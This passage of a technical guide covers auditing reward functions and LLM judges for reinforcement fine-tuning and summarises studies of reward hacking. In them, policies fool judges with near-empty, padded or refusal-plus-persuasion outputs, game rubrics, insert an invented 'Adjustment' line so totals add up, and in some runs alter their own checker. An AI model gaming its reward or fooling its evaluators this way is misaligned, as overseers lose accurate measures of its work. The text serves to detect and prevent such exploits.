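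Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a judge handles difficult cases. Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. People labelled 70.9% of these answers as wrong, so a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 72.6%. Math-Verify reached 76.0%, and the best judges reached 87.9%.

Ordinary tests also leave out the strange answers that a policy may produce during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges can accept answers with almost no content. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 92.4% on VerifyBench, which would put it among the judges that help. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same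 empty phrase.

### What happened in training with rubrics

Judging open-ended answers against a rubric is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 94.0% on VerifyBench, agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of the medical criteria.

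They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the judges' errors before training, as percentages of all criteria.

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

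The false positive rates are higher than these figures because only criteria an answer fails can produce a false positive. If answers fail 70% of the criteria, the weak judge's false positive rate is about 15% in medicine and 28% in science.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in medicine in the same way.

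HealthBench scores confirmed the difference between the judges. The medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For the invoice note, a judge might credit "mentions the discount and its deadline" when the note mentions only the discount. Splitting such a criterion in two would remove this kind of mistake.

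### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical model's answers before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower on every other criterion, by 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

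The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that a good answer includes but cannot list every way an answer can be wrong or too long. A policy that writes invoice notes could likewise learn to mention every payment term it has seen, since most of the criteria would reward this.

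This evidence is limited because all the verdicts come from language models, each training run used a single seed, and nobody has yet tested whether changing the weights would prevent the problem. The same model's HealthBench score had also improved, so its answers were better by the physicians' criteria. But most of those criteria also reward answers for including certain content, so HealthBench may miss the same flaws as the rubrics.

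### Judges that reason before scoring

Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a score. To test whether this makes them safer, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, whose scores they treated as correct. They then used the smaller judges to train policies on general user requests.

Policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning. Their scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented it, although the rubrics raised the training judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

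With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from the gold judge rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the scores were misleading. One policy had learned to decline the task and add text that led the judge to accept declining as right. It did so in all 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the tactic still worked.

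The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% there and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Answers that fool a weaker judge may also fool a stronger one, so the stronger judge cannot be the only check on the weaker one. Someone also has to read a sample of the outputs.

The smaller reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge was only 85.9, lower than that of the judge with rubrics, which the policies exploited in the usual way. Small differences in agreement on a fixed test therefore predict little about what will happen in training. The reasoning judges also had to learn from the gold judge's own reasoning, because policies exploited those trained without it just as they exploited judges that did not reason.

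### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for giving the judge a reference answer, which improved judges' accuracy in VerifyBench and the trained policies in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. This takes little extra work if reference answers already exist. A stronger judge also helps, but it costs more and cannot make up for missing criteria.

Checklists divide a request into simple yes-or-no questions. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test yet trained better policies. This may be because specific questions leave less room for general biases. A judge can still miss problems that the checklist doesn't ask about.

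*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find missing criteria before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the invoice note, the first model might write a note with the right discount and an invented late fee, and the third might then add a criterion against invented terms.

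The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the first model wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it account for much of the gain. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the method can repair only defects that its own models detect, and the policy may find others.

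Rubric dropout, another proposal, omits some criteria at random during training, but the argument for it is less clear. If all criteria have equal weight and the program always omits the same number, an answer's average reward is the same as with the full rubric, so the same answers score best on average. Dropout also cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Any benefit would have to come from how the added noise affects learning, and a builder should compare runs with and without dropout before relying on it. If the program does omit criteria, it should omit the same ones for every answer in a group, so that rewards do not differ merely because answers were scored on different criteria.

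According to Gupta and Joshi, one team reduced its judge's acceptance rate for empty answers to 0.1% by training it on truncated answers labelled as wrong, but did not test the judge as a reward in training. Another team trained a judge on exploits that a search had found, which prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. However, a new search still found inputs that the improved judge accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

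Fixed checks can limit the damage from the judge's remaining errors. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a judge should only advise and that a program's rejection should always override the judge's approval. In a reward function for the invoice note, code could compare every date and amount in the note with the invoice and give a reward of 0 if any is wrong. The judge's score would count only for notes that pass.

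Wahi bases this on experience with programs that rewrite prompts, but one failure he describes could easily occur in reinforcement learning too. An optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a meaningless placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The surrounding program then assumed a rating of 3 out of 5 each time. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the optimiser kept the broken prompt. In training, such a default would reward a policy for answers that stop the judge from returning a rating, whenever the rest of the group scores lower. The program should log the failure and either query the judge again or leave the answer out of the update.

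### When a judge can be the only reward

A judge can be the only reward if it compares fairly short answers with reliable references, gives correct verdicts at least about 92% of the time for each important type of input, and rejects practically all empty, irrelevant or manipulative answers. The builder should measure the judge's accuracy on a sample of the policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and has to test separately whether it rejects the bad answers described above. A judge that checks suppliers' names against the registered name could meet these conditions, although exact match with a list of variants may be cheaper and safer.

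For open-ended text without a complete reference, no judge in these studies was reliable enough to be the only reward in a long training run. Someone training a model to write the invoice note should combine the judge with fixed checks, give substantial weight to criteria that penalize false or unnecessary content, and keep the run short, as DeepSeek did with its learned reward models. People who haven't seen the rubric and don't know which model wrote each note should then compare the trained model's notes with the original model's.

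## Testing the reward function before training

Before training, a builder should check that the task suits reinforcement fine-tuning, then measure how often the reward function errs on the policy's own outputs, and finally search for wrong outputs that earn a high reward. This order saves work because people cannot label outputs reliably until they agree on what a right answer is.

### Does the task suit the method?

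OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning lists conditions that are useful on any service. Experts working independently, with only the instructions and information the model gets, should arrive at the same answers. Before fine-tuning, the model should sometimes succeed, and its scores should not all be at the minimum or the maximum. It should not be able to earn a high reward by guessing.

To test agreement, two accountants could each fill in the fields for the same 50 invoices. If one enters the invoice date and the other the delivery date, the instructions are ambiguous and need a sentence saying which date to use. Any remaining disagreement limits how accurate the reference answers can be. If the two accountants differ on 5% of totals, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2.5%.

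The next test is to run the untrained policy several times on each training invoice. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If the reward function accepts each answer to a prompt with probability q, and the group has G answers, the probability of such a group is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = q^G + (1-q)^G$$

| Share of answers accepted | Groups of 8 without signal | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 |
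|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | under 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight answers, 44% of the groups would give no signal. They also calculated the group size needed for 95% of the signal of a very large group. A prompt that the policy solves half the time needs 11 answers, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

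The builder has to apply the formula to each prompt separately, because an average success rate can mislead. A policy that always reads one half of the invoices correctly and always fails on the other half averages 50%, yet no group gives any signal. But estimates for single prompts are rough. If all 16 attempts at an invoice fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore smooths each prompt's success rate over several passes through the data, and gives less weight to correct answers on prompts that are very easy or very hard.

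The formula counts accepted outputs, whether or not they are right. Suppose the policy never reads a certain invoice correctly and the reward function accepts 1% of wrong outputs. About 8% of groups of eight outputs will contain an accepted one, and each of these groups trains the policy towards a mistake. Someone should read the accepted outputs for such invoices before including those invoices in training.

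A policy can score well by guessing when a field has few possible values. If 95 of 100 invoices are in euros, a policy that always answers "EUR" gets the currency right 95% of the time without reading the invoices. Luo and colleagues saw models reach the right option on multiple-choice questions through faulty reasoning. OpenAI suggests asking for open-ended answers instead, or splitting broad categories into narrower ones. For graders, it advises balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight.

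A simple way to detect the problem is to score each output against the reference answer for a different invoice. The currency would still match about 90% of the time, but the totals almost never would. Any reward that outputs still earn in this test does not depend on reading the right document.

### Running known cases

Before anyone spends time on labelling, the builder can find programming mistakes by testing the reward function on a few dozen handmade outputs whose correct scores are already known. These should also include equivalent rewrites of the reference answers, like those Xin used.

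For graded scores, OpenAI recommends checking that the grader's scores put answers in the same order as experts do. This test suits partial credit and LLM judges because it is often obvious which of two answers is better, even when the exact score each deserves is not.

The program should also log crashes separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's interface for testing graders, for example, returns separate flags for crashes, unreadable samples, refusals by a judge and truncated text.

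### Measuring errors on the policy's own outputs

Before training, the builder should sample outputs from the policy and have people label them without seeing the rewards. Handmade test cases cannot show how often the reward function will err in training, because that depends on what the policy writes.

Suppose accountants label outputs until they have 300 wrong and 300 right ones. Each output comes from a different invoice, since errors on one invoice tend to repeat. The reward function then scores all 600:

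| Outputs | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 wrong | 3 | 297 | 1% false positives | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 300 right | 264 | 36 | 12% false negatives | 9% to 16% |

J is the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. Here it is 1 − 0.01 − 0.12 = 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.91. If the errors were random, training with this reward function would be only slightly slower than with a perfect one. The 36 correct outputs it rejected are worth reading first, because a single formatting rule may have caused most of the rejections.

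Labelling takes longer than the table suggests. If the policy is right 20% of the time, people have to label about 1,500 outputs to find 300 right ones. One shortcut is to draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs instead. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar audit in which one of the researchers independently judged 101 outputs that the checkers had accepted and 76 they had rejected.

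Such a sample measures the share of accepted outputs that are wrong and the share of rejected outputs that are right, which differ from the false positive and false negative rates. With a policy that is right 20% of the time and the error rates in the table, these shares are 4.3% and 2.9%. A builder who took 2.9% for the false negative rate would underestimate it by a factor of four. To recover the real rates, the builder has to weight each share by how often the reward function accepts or rejects the policy's outputs.

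Human labels can also be wrong. If the accountants had mistakenly marked three correct outputs as incorrect, the reward function would appear to have a false positive rate of 1% even if it had produced no false positives. A second person should therefore recheck every case in which the label and the reward disagree.

Labels that a program assigns need the same scrutiny. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a checker accepted 3 of 800 outputs labelled invalid in advance and rejected 6 of 400 labelled valid, for error rates of 0.4% and 1.5%. When people judged 200 of the cases, both rates were 2%. Two errors in a hundred are too few either to show a real difference from the earlier rates or to confirm them.

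### What a clean sample leaves open

If the reward function had accepted none of the 300 wrong outputs, its false positive rate could still be close to 1%. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 wrong outputs is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n cases shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n, about one audit in twenty would still find no errors by luck. To show that a reward function accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong outputs, a builder has to label about 3,000 wrong outputs and find that the reward function accepts none of them. Generating more test cases by program takes less work but does not remove the limit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, which describes automated testing of checkers, warns that a false positive rate of zero applies only to the cases generated.

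A false positive rate near 1% may matter in a long training run. Suppose training takes 500 steps with 256 outputs per step, and half of the 128,000 outputs are wrong. At 1%, the reward function would reward 640 wrong outputs, which may be enough to teach the policy an exploit if they all share a property that the policy can reproduce.

An average error rate can also hide a high error rate on one type of input. Suppose 240 of the 300 right outputs came from ordinary invoices and 60 from credit notes, which record money owed back to the customer. If the reward function rejected 6 of the invoice outputs and 30 of the credit note outputs, its false negative rate would be 2.5% on invoices and 50% on credit notes. The overall rate would still be 12%, but J on credit notes could not exceed 0.5.

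The three false positives might all come from invoices in a foreign currency. If the sample contains only 30 wrong outputs of that type, their false positive rate is 10%, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. The builder should then label more outputs of that type before deciding. In an extreme case from Zhang, a subgroup had only four accepted programs. None had an error, but the true error share could still have been 60%.

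Test results also need a separate breakdown by problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges that had no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report from that study that the judges rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems, but 49.0% to the hardest quarter. The judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer. On hard problems, their solution was often wrong, and 39.1% of the false rejections on those problems contained such a mistake.

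A small audit of each task can predict which tasks will have reward errors during training. Before his experiment with weak unit tests, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs accepted by the weak tests failed additional tests. Across 216 problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the rewarded programs during training. The correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70. The audit predicted which problems would have more false positives but not how much these would matter, since the weak tests hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

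### Searching for worthless outputs that score well

A random sample rarely contains an exploit that the untrained policy produces once in a thousand outputs. The builder therefore has to write some bad outputs deliberately and see what they earn. Useful ones for the invoice model include:

| Deliberately bad output | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all, or valid JSON with an empty list | Credit for format alone |
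| The right line items plus every other amount on the page | No cost for invented items |
| The same plausible output for every invoice | Credit that does not depend on the document |
| The right output with one wrong digit in the total | Too wide a tolerance |
| An invoice note of several pages that mentions every common payment term | A judge that rewards length or coverage |

Training reinforces a bad output whenever its reward is above the average for its group, so the builder should compare that reward with the rewards for the policy's genuine attempts on the same invoices.

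*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probes predict what happens in training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control programs, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The programs have only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features caused each decision. An explanation's true reward was mainly an F1 score over the features it named.

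Before training, they generated explanations of known quality for 60 cases, ranging from accurate to padded with irrelevant features. They then measured each flawed reward function's selection error, or how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The model's true reward before reinforcement learning was 0.73.

| What the reward function checks | Selection error | True reward after training |
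|---|---|---|
| Exactly which features mattered | 0 | 0.87 |
| Whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Recall of the relevant features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Naming more features never lowers an explanation's sufficiency or recall, so the policy learned to pad its explanations. Its sufficiency reward reached 0.94 while the true reward fell. The decision-only reward had the highest selection error but did less damage, because nearly every answer stated the right decision. This made the rewards equal in 137 of 150 steps, so those steps gave no training signal.

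Selection error alone therefore does not rank reward functions by the harm they do. Arunkumar and colleagues also checked whether a reward function scored the probes too high or too low on average, and ran a short pilot to measure how often all rewards in a group were equal. Together, these measurements predicted the kind of failure. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict. The method also needs probes of known quality, which are easy to write for invoices but hard for open-ended advice.

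The builder can use the policy to find weaknesses in the reward function that they have not thought of. They sample many outputs for each invoice, keep the highest-scoring one and have people read it. Picking the best of many samples optimizes against the reward function much as training does, but takes less compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality rises and then falls as the number of samples grows, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that this kind of selection leads to reward hacking when the number of samples is large.

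Suppose the policy always misreads a certain invoice, but the reward function still accepts 1% of its outputs. A single output then has a 1% chance of revealing the reward function's error, while the highest-scoring of 64 outputs has a 47% chance. If the reward is only 0 or 1, many outputs tie for the highest score on easy invoices. People should then focus on invoices where the reward function accepts few outputs, because a larger share of those accepted outputs are false positives.

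### Predicting which weakness the policy will exploit

Most LLM judges accept some worthless answers, and a builder may not be able to fix every case. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show how to tell which of them a policy is likely to exploit first. They define the exposure of a pattern, meaning a recognisable type of worthless answer, as the expected number of times per training step that the policy produces it and the judge accepts it:

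$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of outputs per step, p̂ is the share of the untrained policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of those outputs that the judge accepts. A pattern has no exposure if the policy never produces it, even if the judge would always accept it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 patterns, such as meaningless symbols and bare claims that the answer is correct. The original model produced these only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, so the researchers seeded them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless ones.

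Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting models so that every pattern had each share once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it. They measured both rates before training, using 471 problems for acceptance and 4,000 sampled outputs per starting model and difficulty level for production.

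The main experiment used seven judges and had 36 runs of 300 steps, including three control runs without seeded patterns. Exploitation counted as started when the share of outputs that showed a pattern, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's production rate alone did so in 2.

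Six further runs tested the idea more strictly. In these, the researchers seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. One run had these values, with 256 outputs per step:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's outputs | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share the judge accepts | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

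The policy began exploiting A at step 60, within the range of steps 44 to 153 predicted in a record made before training. Testing the judge alone would have made B look like the greater danger. Using exposure to predict the exploited pattern gave the right answer in all six of these runs.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. Huang and colleagues had used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a second check and had fine-tuned it to make it more accurate. Both the original and the fine-tuned version were among the judges tested. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The more accurate judge was easier to exploit because it accepted more of the patterns that the policy produced.

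#### Why hard prompts matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred among the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all outputs on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

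A pattern is also more likely to score above the average output on hard problems, where the judge accepts fewer ordinary outputs. If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time and ordinary outputs 22% of the time, training makes the pattern more common. Training makes the same pattern rarer if the judge accepts 65% of ordinary outputs. A builder should therefore calculate exposure on the hardest prompts in the training set and compare each pattern's acceptance rate there with that of ordinary outputs.

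#### Using exposure and its limits

A builder can estimate exposure from a few thousand sampled outputs and a list of suspicious patterns. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 outputs, its exposure at 256 outputs per step is at most about 0.19, even if the judge always accepts it. Within 300 steps, the policy in the main runs exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. That threshold is specific to this experiment, and a longer run gives rare patterns more time to spread.

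After the most exposed weakness is fixed, the policy may simply exploit another. In each of four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the policy exploited a different one. Exposure correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later. The builder should recalculate the exposure of the remaining patterns after each repair.

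Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the pattern with lower exposure later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, which favored it once the first pattern filled most of each group.

The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. The policy did not exploit the reward function in the control runs, and nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts exploits that arise without seeding. The method also covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for.

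The timing of exploitation is harder to predict than the pattern. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of the outputs exploited one. Runs with a higher rate of exploitation before training did not always reach that point earlier. For the same starting model, the number of steps to reach it varied widely with the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate.

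A simulator fitted to a few small training runs can predict when exploitation of the reward function will take over in a larger one. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, one such simulator predicted the typical step at which this happened in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. For most builders, the more useful finding is that a reward function that stayed safe in one training setup may fail sooner in another, for example with larger groups.

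### Why a passed audit can expire

An audit can expire because training changes the outputs it described, and the mistakes of a better policy may be harder to recognise.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by having 15 language models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on knowledge and reasoning. The judges recognised right answers about equally well, or slightly better, when a stronger model had written them, but they were much worse at catching a stronger model's wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite this study's finding that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

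If the judge accepts 95% of right answers in both cases, its J falls from 0.63 to 0.12. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips. Stronger ones tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which produced a wrong solution that looked sound.

This experiment compared different models rather than following one policy through training. The judges had no reference answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that a similar decline in checkers with references is still a hypothesis. A wrong total is just as easy to compare with 1,190 euros when a strong model wrote it as when a weak one did. With Zhang's weak unit tests, the share of false positives did not grow either, but the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected more right answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model that scores reasoning steps and lost accuracy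 as reinforcement learning proceeded.

Repeated audits are most important for a judge without a reference answer and least important for an exact comparison of short fields. Before training, a builder can check whether the reward function is likely to become less reliable as the policy improves by adding outputs from a stronger model to the audit, since they may resemble what the policy will write later. If the false positive rate is much higher on these outputs, reliability will probably fall as training succeeds.

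A pilot run of perhaps 50 steps gives more direct evidence, because its outputs come from the policy itself after some training on the reward function. People can label a new sample of these outputs in the same way as before. The old labelled outputs are still useful for catching mistakes after a change to the reward code or the judge's instructions, but checking whether the audit's results still hold for the current policy requires new outputs.

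## Watching the training run and correcting the reward

The training reward rises both when the policy gets better at its task and when it exploits an error in the reward function. A builder has to score some of the policy's outputs with a trusted check throughout the run to distinguish the two. If the reward and the trusted score diverge, the right correction depends on the kind of error.

### What to record

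Every 25 to 50 steps, the current policy should answer a few hundred held-out prompts, and both the reward function and the trusted check should score those answers. Comparing the training reward with a trusted score on other prompts is less informative, because a gap between them may arise from the policy having memorised some training examples. For invoices, the trusted check can be a strict comparison with references that accountants have confirmed. For free text, someone has to read a sample each time.

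The same answers give up-to-date error rates. Egashira and colleagues recomputed the checker's false positive and false negative rates at every step, using the 256 answers that training had produced anyway. If the checker's errors are random, these rates stay constant. A rising false positive rate means that the policy is exploiting an error, or that its remaining mistakes have become harder to detect. A falling false negative rate often means that the policy has learned to avoid a format the checker rejects.

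Several other measurements need no trusted check or only a small one:

- Answer length can reveal padding or a drift towards empty answers.
- Repeated openings and phrases can reveal a trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite ten runs with a yes-or-no judge, of which five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that took over within about 170 steps.
- Invalid outputs, crashes and missing verdicts need separate counts, because all three can look like wrong answers.
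- Results for each problem can reveal losses that an average hides. In one study of training without reference answers, models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.
- A test of unrelated abilities can reveal wider damage. In a study by Cai and colleagues, noisy rewards cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

Someone should also read outputs at each evaluation, or use an agent like the one built for rubric rewards to search the logs for patterns that are becoming more common.

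Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, is a poor indicator of whether training is going well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy rose in some runs as entropy increased and in others as it decreased. A decline in suspicious outputs doesn't show that a run is safe either. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could alter their own checker, where early attempts to do so failed and became less frequent before later ones succeeded.

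### An invoice run that goes wrong

Suppose the invoice reward function accepts any valid output whose line items and tax add up to the total. Every 100 steps, the policy processes the same 400 held-out invoices, and accountants' references show which outputs are right. If the reward function accepts every right output, its false positive rate is the share of outputs it accepts minus the share that are right, divided by the share that are wrong.

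| Step | Accepted by the reward function | Right by the trusted check | False positive rate | Outputs with an "Adjustment" line | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 100 | 64% | 58% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 77% | 69% | 26% | 4% | 1% |
| 300 | 86% | 71% | 52% | 11% | 0% |
| 400 | 93% | 70% | 77% | 20% | 0% |
| 500 | 98% | 61% | 95% | 35% | 0% |

For the first 200 steps, both scores rise together. The policy then learns to add an invented line item called "Adjustment" whenever its amounts do not add up. By step 500 it does this even on invoices it used to read correctly, and J, which measures how well the reward function separates right from wrong outputs, has fallen from 0.90 to 0.05. Average output length would barely reveal the problem, because a 20-token line in 35% of outputs adds only 7 tokens on average.

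The team should stop the run at step 400 because the accepted share has risen 16 points since step 200, while the trusted score has risen only one. It should keep the checkpoint from step 200, although the trusted score peaked at step 300. The two-point gain between those checkpoints is only eight invoices. If the later policy fixed 16 of the earlier policy's errors and made 8 new ones, the standard error of the difference would be √24, or about five invoices, so the gain could be chance.

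The mistakes at step 300 are also more harmful. Accounting software can easily catch a total that does not add up, but an adjustment line hides the mistake. The share of outputs that are wrong but still add up rises from 8% to 15% between the two checkpoints. The team should test the chosen checkpoint on new invoices before using it, because choosing the best of several noisy scores makes the checkpoint look better than it is.

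### Why a better benchmark score does not prove the reward sound

A policy can improve on a benchmark even if the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the same mathematics problems with different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
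|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

By contrast, Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards not based on correct answers changed the Qwen model's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

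The starting score is also disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. Graphcore Research's summary of the debate, *Spurious Rewards*, gives an alternative baseline of 64.3%, which would shrink the gain from random rewards to 6.5 points and the gain from correct ones to 14.2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat template lowers the untrained model's score, so part of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the template.

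#### Clipping

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which usually limits the change in a token's probability to 20% per update. A probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% only to 1.2%, so clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

For this model, one such habit is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. It did so in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same habit can hurt another model. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" destroyed accuracy.

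When Shao, Li and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although some runs did well by chance. By contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution.

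#### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues propose instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. They calculate how much of the advantage due to correct answers a coin toss takes away. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is

$$E[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, this loss is 4 if half are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are. That fits their observation that more accurate models train more steadily. But the loss is also 1.75 if only two are correct, and it always equals the whole signal that a perfect reward would have given, so the formula does not explain where an improvement comes from.

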